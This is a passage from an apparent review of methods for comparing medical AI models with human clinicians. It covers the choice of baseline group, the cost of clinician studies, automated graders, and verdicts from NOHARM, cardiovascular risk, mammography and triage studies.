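All the physicians had to type to the patients in a chat window, which was unfamiliar to them but was the AI system's usual medium. They couldn't examine patients, see them wince or hear hesitation in their voices.

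Some of the AI's lead may therefore come from having physicians consult by chat. At the Boston clinic that tried Google's AMIE, where staff saw patients in the ordinary way, AMIE's management plans and the staff's didn't differ significantly in safety. This is only weak evidence, because the version of the system, the patients and the measures all differed from those in the trials with actors. A direct test would have the same physicians do some consultations by chat and others face to face.

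Chat is the right test condition, however, for a company that wants to run a text-only medical service, because its human competitors would also be typing. Those competitors would be good at it, so the company should compare its model with clinicians who have had months of practice with chat consultations.

### Should the clinicians have AI too?

If most American physicians already use language models, a baseline of unaided physicians reflects a way of working that is disappearing. The same supplement lists three studies that tested physicians alone, physicians with AI, and the AI alone.

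| Test | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six cases (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, five cases (GPT-4) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Journal puzzles, correct diagnosis in first ten (Google's model) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In each study, physicians with AI scored higher than those without it but lower than the AI alone. An unaided baseline is therefore probably too low for a hospital whose doctors consult a model every day. But these studies measured diagnosis and thoroughness, and AI assistance could affect severe errors differently.

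The 89% that o1-preview scored on the management cases should also be compared with the right group of physicians. Brodeur and colleagues compared it with a median of 41% for physicians who had access to GPT-4, an older and much weaker model, but didn't test physicians with access to o1-preview. Those physicians might have scored close to 89% if they had adopted its suggestions, but access doesn't guarantee that. In the diagnostic trial, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet physicians who could use it scored only two points higher than those who couldn't.

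That result also casts doubt on a suggestion by Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted by the Science Media Centre, that physicians with GPT-4 may have unconsciously deferred to it in the management cases. Xing's evidence is that they scored 41% and GPT-4 alone scored 42%, but similar medians can arise without deference. In the diagnostic cases, many physicians evidently didn't follow GPT-4 closely enough. We would need the physicians' individual answers to know when they copied it.

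All three studies in the table also fit the prediction that physicians who correct an AI may make care worse, although the difference in the management cases was less than one point. Khosla Ventures, which invests in AI and so has an interest in promoting this prediction, has posted a *JAMA* article that argues for it. But the choice of baseline doesn't depend on whether the prediction is true. If patients are now treated by doctors using AI, a new system would replace that combination, so it is the baseline even if it works poorly.

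A fair comparison needs an unaided group alongside the assisted one, because assisted doctors can adopt the errors of the model under test. Suppose that unaided doctors make severe errors in 5% of cases and a model does so in 8%. If doctors start using that model and accept everything it recommends, their rate rises to 8%. A researcher who tested only assisted doctors would conclude that the model is as safe as they are, and would miss that it had made them more dangerous. Testing an unaided group on the same cases would reveal the increase. NOHARM's trial included physicians with and without AI, so it allows both comparisons.

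### Matching the comparison to the use

The right comparison group is the people who would otherwise do the job, with the tools they would otherwise have. This group changes with how the model is used.

| Intended use of the model | Clinicians to compare it with | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients ask it instead of seeing a family doctor | Family doctors with all levels of experience, from the same country | An ordinary appointment, with medical records, references and any AI the doctors already use |
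| A company offers medical advice by text | Clinicians who work for text-based services | The same chat window, after plenty of practice |
| Nurses in a remote clinic ask it for advice | The doctors those nurses can reach now | Short answers, with the same instructions for doctors and model |
| A hospital uses it to sort arriving emergency patients | Triage nurses and emergency doctors | Only what is known on arrival, scored on missed emergencies as well as false alarms |
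| Generalists ask it instead of a specialist | Specialists who normally answer such requests | The same written request and the same records |
| Hospital doctors use it as a second opinion | Similar doctors without it | Normal work, with each group's final decisions scored |

Some uses have more than one fair comparison, since patients with and without a family doctor may ask the same chatbot the same question. Researchers should report each comparison separately, because an average would not accurately describe either group.

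Brodeur and colleagues' comparison of o1 with two internists fits one use quite well, though two is far too few. When a patient is about to enter a medical ward, another internist is a natural source of a second opinion. But Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told Narang in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026) that the most obvious use is to spot when a doctor may be going wrong and give an early warning. For that purpose, a score of 67.1% against 55.3% isn't enough. A hospital would need to know how many of its doctors' missed diagnoses the warnings corrected, and how often a warning led a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

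## What does a clinician distribution cost, and how often is one collected?

At American rates of pay, a distribution of clinician performance costs roughly $100,000 to several hundred thousand dollars, and most researchers collect something much smaller. Most of the money pays clinicians to answer the cases and to score the answers.

### Adding up the cost

The cost of clinicians' answers is the number of clinicians × cases per clinician × hours per case × hourly pay. If 100 clinicians each answer 30 cases at 15 minutes per case, they need 100 × 30 × 0.25 = 750 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, their answers cost $112,500, or $37.50 per answer. Ten clinicians would need 75 hours and cost $11,250.

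The same price per answer gives a cost for each of the designs worked out earlier.

| Aim | Answers | Hours | Cost of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severe error rate | 1,000 | 250 | $37,500 |
| Percentile rank on a graded score | 2,000 | 500 | $75,000 |
| Error rates of the weakest 5% | About 6,700 | 1,675 | About $251,000 |
| Percentile rank on severe errors | 10,000 | 2,500 | $375,000 |

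Ranking a model on severe errors costs ten times as much as estimating the clinicians' mean, which is probably one reason so many studies report only a mean.

Researchers also have to write the cases, find the clinicians, get ethics approval and score the answers. The next table adds the cost of this work for a study in which every clinician answers the same 30 cases, assuming that physicians earn $150 an hour and office staff earn $50.

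| Item | Assumption | 100 clinicians | 10 clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 15 minutes per case | $112,500 | $11,250 |
| Scoring by hand | Three physicians, 5 minutes each per answer | $112,500 | $11,250 |
| Writing and reviewing cases | One physician hour per case | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Recruitment and payment | Two staff hours per clinician | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Ethics application | 40 staff hours | $2,000 | $2,000 |
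| Total | | $241,500 | $30,000 |

Scoring costs as much as answering in this estimate, because three graders spending five minutes each take as long as one clinician answering for 15. The five minutes and the staff hours are guesses, but Goh and colleagues used three graders for the 400 responses in their management trial.

### Times and rates from real studies

Fifteen minutes per case is realistic, if slightly generous. In their diagnosis trial, Goh and colleagues told physicians to put quality ahead of finishing. The 25 physicians without GPT-4 had an hour each and completed 119 cases, so they averaged at most 12.6 minutes per case. At that speed, the $112,500 estimate falls to about $94,500. The Kenyan doctors usually took 10 to 15 minutes.

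The hour for writing and reviewing each case comes from *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. Its plan allowed 30 minutes to write a case and 15 for each of two reviewers. The physicians received about 860,000 yen for 80 cases, or 10,750 yen an hour.

Pay varies enormously between countries. The table applies several rates to the same 750 hours, at 150 yen or 120 taka to the dollar.

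| Source of the hourly rate | Rate | Cost of 750 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sample text in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, an invented example | $200 | $150,000 |
| Assumption used above | $150 | $112,500 |
| *JHealthBench-L*, Japan | About $72 | About $54,000 |
| *BanTMedQA*, Bangladesh | About $3.30 to $5 | $2,500 to $3,750 |

Physicians earned the last rate for writing answers for *BanTMedQA* (2026), a test in Bangla. It was somewhat above the hourly equivalent of a new government doctor's pay. But researchers can't save money by testing doctors in Bangladesh if the model will advise patients in the United States.

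Some recruits also drop out. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 4 of 21 physicians withdrew for lack of time. At that rate, a researcher would need to recruit 124 clinicians to keep 100. Dropouts cost little if clinicians are paid per case, but they could bias the results, since the busiest clinicians may also make the most mistakes.

Ethics approval is often simple for tests that use written cases. For *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment*, the University of Pennsylvania's review board exempted a test in which volunteer students and residents ordered scans for simulated patients. The test used public data with identities removed and posed minimal risk.

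Time can be a bigger obstacle than money. Goh and colleagues' management trial took nearly five months to test 92 physicians, and a developer can replace a model in less time.

### Finding the clinicians

Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) had difficulty finding qualified clinicians for *SAFE-Teen*, a study of how safely chatbots talk to teenagers about their mental health. More than 100 people answered an advertisement for licensed clinicians with direct experience treating adolescents. The study lead and a psychiatrist interviewed 19 and hired seven, after a paid trial in which candidates drafted scenarios and reviewed one another's. Five more clinicians came through earlier collaborations, making 12. At the same rate, hiring 100 clinicians through this process would take more than 1,400 applications and about 270 interviews.

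Those 12 clinicians wrote scenarios, helped to develop the rubric and checked the automated grader. They didn't take the test, so *SAFE-Teen* has no human baseline. The strict selection made sense for that work, but it would skew a distribution of clinician performance, because a work trial screens out weaker clinicians whose results should be included. Checking test takers' licences and recent practice should be enough, which makes each one much cheaper to recruit.

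Recruiting dozens of specialists is feasible. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* enrolled 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. But they completed only 556 case evaluations, an average of fewer than six each, and just 44 participants worked without AI.

### What researchers usually collect

Medical imaging has a longer record of comparing AI with clinicians. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 such studies published up to June 2019. The studies had between 1 and 157 clinicians, and the median study had five, four of them experts. Only 14 studies reported a sample-size calculation, yet 61 stated in their abstracts that the AI was at least comparable to clinicians.

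These studies had many cases but few clinicians, the reverse of the kidney trial. Their median test set had 337 images, and in most studies every clinician read the whole set. Some reported results for each clinician, usually in an appendix.

Later reviews don't show clear improvement. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a review of cancer studies, found an average of 12 clinicians per model, with a range of 1 to 109. That average isn't comparable with Nagendran and colleagues' median of five, because one study with 109 clinicians raises an average much more than a median. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* found four studies that compared AI with clinicians, with 13 clinicians in total. In *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*,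 8 of 20 studies compared the AI only with the reference standard.

Even a small baseline is more useful when researchers report each person's results. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted the same 30 written cases into three levels of heart risk. Their agreement with the correct levels ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Five of 11 models equalled or beat the clinicians' pooled figure of 0.52, but several models made two-level errors, which no clinician did. At $37.50 an answer, the clinicians' 240 answers would cost $9,000, though the actual cost would probably be much lower because choosing a level is quicker than writing advice.

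Human baselines are often missing or incompletely reported outside medicine too. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 papers that introduced tests of how well AI systems answer questions about images. Only 49 of the papers gave any human baseline, and 28 of those reported a score without saying how many people had taken the test. Only one mentioned a time limit.

Kang and colleagues then showed that the way people are tested can change how models compare with them. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right, and 13 of 20 models beat them. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0% right, and only six models did better.

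### A reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for much more than human scores with a measure of uncertainty. Developers who use a human baseline get full marks only if they also report:

- the number of people, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them
- any differences between their test and the model's
- the time they had and the time they used, the resources they could consult, and what motivated them to do well.

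The standard requires a developer without a human baseline to explain why it has none, and suggests giving a rough estimate if the reason is cost. These requirements are sensible, but a developer can meet all of them by reporting a mean and a confidence interval, without showing how much the experts differed.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three safety reports that developers had published before the standard existed. All three reports included a version of the same virology test. OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 gave human scores for the test, but Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models.

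Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's results. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, which is far more informative than the fact that it beat its predecessors. Reed and colleagues point out that the comparison is flawed on the virology test, where the experts had to find every correct option while Gemini had to pick only one.

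### Giving each clinician fewer cases

The simplest way to save money is to split the cases among the clinicians. If 100 clinicians answer six cases each instead of 30, the answers cost $22,500 instead of $112,500. Splitting the cases works for estimating mean performance, but six cases are too few to tell safe clinicians from unsafe ones.

Kang and colleagues avoided this problem when they split their questions among participants. Each of their 120 main participants answered 240 of the 960 questions, and every question still got at least four online answers under each viewing condition. But each question had only two options and took seconds to answer. A clinician who spent 15 minutes on each of 240 cases would need 60 hours.

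Splitting questions among physicians can also change what the baseline measures. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, five physicians shared 90 questions. They got 73.3% right when one physician answered alone and 91.7% right when two answered and an adjudicator settled their disagreements. The questions differed, so luck may explain part of the gap. The overall figure of 85.6% combines both methods, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of either one.

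### Reusing one baseline for many models

Testing another model costs far less than testing another clinician. Generating answers from five commercial models cost $16.30 in *JHealthBench-L*. If researchers compare 20 models with one $241,500 clinician baseline, the baseline costs about $12,000 per model.

However, once researchers publish the cases, the text can end up in the data used to train later models, whose scores may then rise without their advice getting any safer. Keeping the cases secret prevents this but stops outsiders from testing new models on them. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) released GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of physicians' scores from seven earlier studies. For the cases from Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, they released the answers, the scores and the final diagnoses but not the case text.

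*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) suggests encrypting test items or adding a unique identifier to them. An identifier helps only if developers use it to filter their training data. It would be safer for an independent body to hold the cases and run each new model on them itself.

Baselines also go out of date because clinicians change how they work. Only 24% of the physicians in Goh and colleagues' management trial, which ended in April 2024, called themselves frequent users of language models. In a more recent trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 95.6% of the students had used one before. We can't tell from these figures how fast use has grown, because the second includes people who had only tried a model, and students are not physicians. But a baseline from early 2024 reflects doctors with much less experience of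 AI than today's.

An old baseline of unaided clinicians may also no longer reflect how clinicians perform without AI today. Years of working with AI could have improved or weakened their skills, and we can't tell which without retesting them. Retesting 20 clinicians on 30 cases would cost $22,500 plus scoring, and would at least reveal a large change in average performance.

### Pooling data across institutions

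Several hospitals could each test a few clinicians and combine the results, but they would have to agree on the cases, instructions and rubric before they started. GRAND-ROUNDS contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. But those clinicians took part in different studies with different tasks and rubrics, so the scores for their answers don't form a single distribution.

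Privacy also limits what data can be pooled. Buckley and colleagues couldn't release the emergency-room cases from Boston or their scores, because they contain protected health information. The public version of GRAND-ROUNDS has 7,395 scores, about a fifth fewer than the full collection.

A pooled sample can also be less varied than it sounds. The kidney trial's participants came from nine countries, but 87 of the 97 were from France.

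### Automated graders

Replacing human graders with a language model saves the most money on scoring. One of the model graders used for *JHealthBench-L* made 30,780 judgements for $28.70, about a tenth of a cent each. At that price, scoring 3,000 answers with 20 rubric items each would cost about $56 instead of $112,500.

Buckley and colleagues tested how well such graders match physicians. They counted two scores as agreeing if they were within one point on a five-point scale or, for most tasks, within 10% of the maximum score. The table shows the best of three leading models, all since replaced by newer ones.

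| Answers to grade | Agreement between physicians | Best model's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Journal puzzle cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Notes on virtual patients | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency-room diagnoses | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Goh and colleagues' diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Goh and colleagues' management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

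No single model matched the physicians' grading on all five tasks, and changing the grader can shift a score by as much as the difference being studied. On the diagnostic cases, Gemini and the physicians both gave the answers an average of 74%, while GPT-5 gave the same answers 59% and Claude 57%. If a researcher used Claude to score a new model and compared the result with the physicians' old hand-graded scores, the model could look 17 points worse than it was.

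Buckley and colleagues also trained a grader, PrecepTron, to imitate the physicians who had scored each task. Using 2 to 46 training cases per task, it matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three of the five tasks. It is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, so patient records can stay there. It also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading. A researcher could therefore use it to score a new model and the physicians' old answers by the same standard, which solves one of the main problems with historical comparators. But because PrecepTron imitates physicians' scoring, it will be too lenient if they were, and reproducing their results doesn't show that they were right.

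Cheap grading also lets researchers check a test before they pay clinicians to take it. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of each journal puzzle. Its list of ten diagnoses included the right one 42% of the time, but its first choice was right only 12% of the time. If a model can score well before reading most of the case, the test probably rewards good guesses, and paying 100 clinicians to take it would be a poor use of money.

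The main problem with using automated graders to measure safety is that severe errors are rare. Suppose 5% of answers contain a severe error, and a grader catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the safe answers. It would be right about 95% of the time but would flag 9.25% of answers, nearly double the true rate of severe errors. High agreement can be misleading in practice too. The grader in *SAFE-Teen* matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of judgements, but most of those judgements were about whether a safety criterion applied to a conversation. After correction for chance, agreement was only 0.63.

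Physicians can correct many of these mistakes without scoring every answer. In the example, the grader would flag about 280 of 3,000 answers. If three physicians checked all of those and a random 300 of the rest, the work would take about 145 hours in total and cost about $22,000, a fifth of the cost of scoring everything by hand. However, the grader would miss about 15 severe errors, and the random 300 would probably include only one or two of them.

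## How has the verdict on safety changed with the human comparison?

A model's answers can look dangerous when scored against a specialist's rubric but safer than a doctor's when compared with those of generalists. NOHARM, the benchmark from Wu and colleagues, shows how much these verdicts can differ. Over two versions, it compared models with specialists' judgements, generalists, generalists who had AI, and doing nothing.

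### How NOHARM scores an answer

The 100 cases came from a collection of 16,399 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care. Removing older cases and those without a specialist's reply left 4,356, from which three physicians picked 149 candidates. A candidate entered the test only if every specialist who reviewed it approved. The final set has ten cases from each of ten specialties.

Wu and colleagues then asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions on each case. Merging similar suggestions left 4,249 possible actions, which the physician panel rated for potential harm. In the team's simplified example, a patient with an ordinary urinary infection needs a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. An answer is penalised for leaving out the antibiotic or for adding opioids for the pain. If two antibiotics are equally good, there is no penalty for choosing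 either one.

Because the list came from models, it may suit models better than people. A doctor who thinks of a sensible alternative that no model suggested gets no credit for it, and may lose marks for leaving out the listed action. But a doctor who suggests something unusual and dangerous escapes a penalty if it isn't on the list. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

The version from December 2025 summarises the errors in several ways. The simplest is the share of cases in which an answer contains at least one potentially severe error. There are also three scores:

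- Safety gives a mild error 1 point, a moderate error 5 and a severe error 25. It adds up the points for each case, stops at 25, and converts the result to a percentage. An answer with one moderate and three mild errors has 8 points, so its score is 1 − 8/25, or 68%. One severe error brings the score to zero, and a second makes no further difference.
- Completeness is the share of cases in which the answer includes every action whose omission could cause at least moderate harm.
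- Restraint compares appropriate recommendations with those of uncertain value. It falls when an answer includes many tests or treatments that may not be worth doing.

### Ten internists in December 2025

The December version compared 31 models with ten board-certified internists. Each internist answered ten cases and could search the internet and medical references but not use AI. On Safety, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than the internists, and the internists scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models, which puts them about two-thirds of the way from the weakest models to the best. The average model scored 15.6 points higher than the internists on Completeness, and their Restraint scores did not differ.

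A 9.7-point lead on Safety could come from one fewer severe error in every ten cases or from one fewer moderate error in every two. The difference would matter a great deal to patients, but the score doesn't show which kind of error was reduced.

Another weakness is how the cases were chosen. The internists worked on a subset of 30, which took from each specialty the cases on which the average model had done best, worst and in the middle. If models do well on nine cases in a specialty and terribly on one, the terrible case makes up a tenth of the full test but a third of the subset, so models look worse beside the doctors than they should. The bias runs the other way if models do unusually well on one case and poorly on the rest. A random subset would have avoided this bias.

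A model's instructions also affect the comparison. Wu and colleagues gave some models one prompt that asked for no more than five options unless more were necessary, and another that asked for the most benefit and the least harm. The second prompt made both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash less restrained, but GPT-5 became safer and Gemini became more dangerous. Rewording a prompt could therefore widen or narrow a model's lead over the internists without changing its medical knowledge.

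The researchers also tested teams of models, in which one model wrote the advice and one or two others revised it to reduce harm. The five best teams of three scored 8.0 points higher on Safety than the five best single models. That gain is nearly as large as the best model's lead over the internists, who worked alone. If a hospital plans to use three models in sequence, a fair human comparison would let the internist consult a colleague.

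No model looks safe when judged only against the specialists' rubric. The best model's answers could have caused severe harm in about 9% of cases, and the worst model's in 22%. No model included all the important actions in more than 67.1% of cases. A hospital that wanted a substitute for specialists would reject all 31 models, but the internists might not meet its standard either.

Wu and colleagues conclude that doing nothing carried more potential harm than any model they tested. This is true by number of cases, since doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in about 29% of them, more than any model. But the two weakest models, o4 mini and GPT-4o mini, made more severe errors, about 40 each across the 100 cases compared with 29 for doing nothing. Their errors were concentrated in fewer patients. Counting cases makes sense if one severe error already puts a patient in danger and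 a second adds little. If each error adds its own danger, these two models may be worse than no advice.

### 101 generalists in July 2026

For the July 2026 version, 101 generalists each answered two cases without AI and four with it, giving 606 answers in total. This is a much better sample than the ten internists for estimating an average, but two unaided cases per physician are far too few to rank individuals.

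The comparison also shifted from harm to F1, which Wu and colleagues used to score the physicians. F1 combines recall, the share of needed actions that the physician recommended, with precision, the share of recommended actions that were appropriate. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If the rubric for the 70-year-old man with the headache and aching jaw lists five appropriate actions, one doctor might recommend all of them except a follow-up call, and another all of them except the steroids. If neither adds anything inappropriate, both have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89, but only the second doctor's omission puts the man's sight at risk.

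There is no severe-harm rate for physicians to compare with the models' range of 2.9% to 24.6%. There is also none for AI-assisted generalists, who may be the most relevant comparison for American hospitals now. A rise in F1 when physicians have AI would mean that their plans had become more complete or more precise, but it wouldn't show whether they made fewer severe errors.

| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
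|---|---|---|
| Cases with potential for severe harm, best to worst model | 9% to 22% | 2.9% to 24.6% |
| The same, for doing nothing | 29% | 37% |
| Physicians | 10 internists, 10 cases each | 101 generalists, 6 cases each |
| Did physicians have AI? | No | In four of their six cases |
| Physicians' results | Safety, Completeness and Restraint | F1 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the team changed both the scoring and the selection of cases between December and July. The rate for doing nothing rose from 29% to 37%, even though an adviser that never recommends anything can't get worse. A model with a rate of 10% in both versions may therefore have improved or worsened.

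Some of the best model's improvement is probably real. Its rate was 30% of the rate for doing nothing in December and 8% in July. The physicians' results can't be compared in the same way because the two versions use different measures. Showing that the best model's lead over doctors has grown since December would require the same physicians, or at least the same score, in both versions.

The verdicts from both versions are therefore quite different from one another.

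| Compared with | Verdict on the models |
|---|---|
| The specialists' rubric | All make potentially severe errors, though the best does so in only 2.9% of cases in the July version |
| Generalists without AI | In December, the best model was safer and the weakest were more dangerous |
| Generalists with AI | No verdict on severe harm, because the measure was F1 |
| Doing nothing | All are safer if we count cases, but the weakest in December were not if we count errors |

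The last row is the most useful for a patient who can't see a doctor. A hospital choosing between models could find the safest one using the first row, which doesn't require testing any physicians. To decide whether to change who gives the advice, the hospital could use only the middle two rows, and their evidence is the weakest.

### Heart risk: eight clinicians and a spreadsheet

The verdict on a model can change with the choice of human comparison, even when the cases, the score and the models stay the same. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians and 11 older models sorted cases into three levels of heart risk. Individual clinicians' agreement with the correct levels, set by three senior cardiologists, ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and the pooled figure was 0.52. The best model, GPT-4o, reached 0.69, which is above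 the pooled figure but below the highest clinician score.

| Standard | Models that meet it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| At least as accurate as the weakest clinician | 11 |
| At least as accurate as the clinicians pooled | 8 |
| The same, and no errors of two levels | 5 |
| At least as accurate as the best clinician | 0 |

According to the paper's text, five models equalled or beat the pooled clinicians, but its detailed results list eight at 0.52 or above. The clinicians saw only the Portuguese versions of the cases, while the models' main figures combine Portuguese and English. The count is still eight using only the Portuguese results.

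An error of two levels means calling a very-high-risk patient low-to-moderate risk, or the reverse. A patient whose risk is underestimated this way may go without needed treatment. No clinician made a two-level error, but six models did, including three of the eight that matched the pooled clinicians on agreement. A hospital that looked only at agreement would have missed this difference.

The evidence is much stronger against some of those models than others. A two-level error is possible only when the correct answer is at one end of the scale, as it was in 17 of the 30 cases. The eight clinicians therefore had 136 chances to make one and made none. GPT-5 Nano made seven in at most 34 chances, which is clearly worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made one in 34 chances, which is too few to show that it's more dangerous than the clinicians.

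Heart risk also has a standard that doesn't depend on how well clinicians perform. European guidelines include a formula, SCORE2, that estimates a person's ten-year risk from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. It applied to 20 of the 30 cases. For those cases, the researchers used a spreadsheet to apply the formula to the values each model had extracted from the text. Agreement rose from 0.15–0.61 when the models worked out the risk themselves to 0.85–0.90 with the spreadsheet.

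GPT-4o's risk estimates were about as good as a typical clinician's and clearly worse than a spreadsheet's. The prompt didn't include the formula, so the models had to recall it, and they were much better at finding the numbers than at calculating with them. The paper cites surveys in which fewer than half of clinicians regularly use a formal calculator, which may help explain why the pooled figure of 0.52 was so easy to beat. Matching the doctors is a poor reason to rely on the model's estimate when a simple tool outperforms both.

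### Mammograms: matching the average, finding different cancers

Breast imaging studies have used much larger groups of readers. *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (Rodriguez-Ruiz et al., 2019) compared one system with 101 radiologists from nine earlier reading studies. The system's overall accuracy was no worse than the radiologists' average and higher than that of 61% of them. It would have been fair to report that the system matched radiologists, that it beat most of them, or that dozens of them were at least as good. The 61% figure is only a rough ranking, because radiologists in different studies had read different images.

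Later comparisons have used more readers. *The top 100 most-cited articles on artificial intelligence in breast radiology* describes a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues that compared an AI system with 552 readers and found no difference in performance. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) used results from 1,258 readers and 1,200 mammograms. Both studies drew on PERFORMS, a quality assurance scheme in which readers for the British screening programme interpret test images. A profession that already tests its members can supply a distribution of clinician performance with little extra work.

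Taib and colleagues also tested two ways of deciding whether a reader has found a cancer, scoring the system and the readers once by breast and once by the exact location of the cancer. A reader who marks a harmless shadow in the breast that contains the cancer gets credit only when scored by breast. The scoring method could affect a system and a radiologist differently, so a system that matches radiologists by breast might not match them by location.

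Test images can't show how a system would do across a whole screening programme. For *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, researchers ran a system on 249,402 past screenings in southern Denmark. Two radiologists had originally read each one, with a further decision if they disagreed. The researchers set the system's cut-off for calling a mammogram abnormal so that its sensitivity matched the average of the first readers. (They also tried matching the average specificity, with similar results.)

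| Cancers flagged | First readers | AI, matched on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening had found | 1,252 | 1,166 |
| Cancers that came to light between screenings | 39 | 126 |
| Total (of 2,033) | 1,291 | 1,292 |

The totals are equal because the researchers chose the cut-off to make them match. At that cut-off, the system also raised about 500 more false alarms, a small number in a quarter of a million screenings. By these averages, replacing the first reader with AI would seem to change very little.

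The system and the radiologists found different cancers. The system missed 86 more of the cancers that screening had found, and flagged 87 more of those the programme had missed. A programme that used it alongside the radiologists might catch more cancers than one that used it in place of a radiologist. The gain would depend on whether the final decision followed the system when it was right. The first readers had also flagged 39 of the missed cancers, but the programme still sent those women home.

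The comparison probably favours the radiologists a little. They called women back for further tests, so a cancer they flagged was likely to be confirmed. A cancer that only the system flagged counted as a correct detection only if it was diagnosed within 24 months. If a slow-growing cancer took longer to be diagnosed, the system's flag would have counted as a false alarm.

The system's cut-off was set to match the average radiologist in the region. A lower cut-off would have matched radiologists who miss fewer cancers, but would have caused more false alarms. Because radiologists differ so much in how many cancers they miss, a programme with unusually good radiologists could get worse results by adopting a system set to the regional average.

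### Triage: when physicians set their own standard

In the Danish study, human decisions influenced which cancers counted. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), physicians' judgement set the entire standard. Ten physicians and five older models answered three yes-or-no questions about written cases: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, a referral or another medical resource. Three physicians read each original case, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer.

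The study, from September 2026, plots two kinds of mistake against each other. "Harm" covers care that a physician or model wrongly recommends or withholds, and "overburden" covers unnecessary escalation, such as sending someone to a clinic who could have stayed at home. Plotting both is useful because a model that sent every patient to hospital would never withhold urgent care, so it would look ideal on a chart of missed emergencies alone. The physicians were close to the corner of the chart where both rates are low, while most of the models overburdened the health service more than the physicians did.

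The physicians had an advantage, however, because their own votes helped to decide which answers were correct. If three physicians answered every question by tossing a coin, all three would agree a quarter of the time, and all would be scored as correct. The rest of the time, the two in the majority would be scored as correct. Their average score would be 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 67%, or 75%, while a model that tossed a coin would score 50%.

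The results show roughly how much this mattered. The team also wrote altered versions of the cases, and no physician saw more than one version of a case, so those who read an altered version were scored against other people's votes. The table averages the three questions.

| Version of the case | Physicians | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 91.7% | 89.9% |
| Patient's gender swapped | 88.2% | 88.7% | 80.3% |
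| More dramatic wording | 83.6% | 79.9% | 70.9% |

When the patient's gender was swapped, the physicians' score fell by 2.3 points. The swap itself may have caused some of that drop, so the advantage from voting was probably no more than a couple of points. That is still enough to affect the verdict on the original cases, where GPT-4o led by 1.2 points and Qwen2.5 trailed by 0.6.

With the dramatic wording, GPT-4o went from slightly ahead of the physicians to slightly behind, even though the wording only added mild emphasis to what the patient had written, such as "really" before a description of pain. The gap was widest on whether the patient should come in, where GPT-4o scored 80.5% and the physicians 87.8%. GPT-4o was still ahead on whether the patient could manage at home. The team reworded cases from only two of its four sources this way, so the rows of the table don't cover the same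 cases. But GPT-4o had led on the original cases from both of those sources, so the mix of cases doesn't explain the reversal.

To test whether the rewording might have changed the medical facts, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority vote stayed the same. On those cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5's by 13.0. The physicians' stability is partly a result of this selection. The models' losses are better evidence, because the selection did not force the models to change their answers.

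A majority vote also can't reveal a mistake that most physicians share. If the practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey had voted on the man with the positive urine culture, a model that correctly withheld antibiotics would have been marked wrong. Some of the models' "overburden" could likewise be justified caution, and the physicians' "harm" could look low partly because of shared complacency. Checking this would require a standard based on patient outcomes or, as in that survey, a panel that had studied the evidence.

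### Suicide risk: clinicians who only grade

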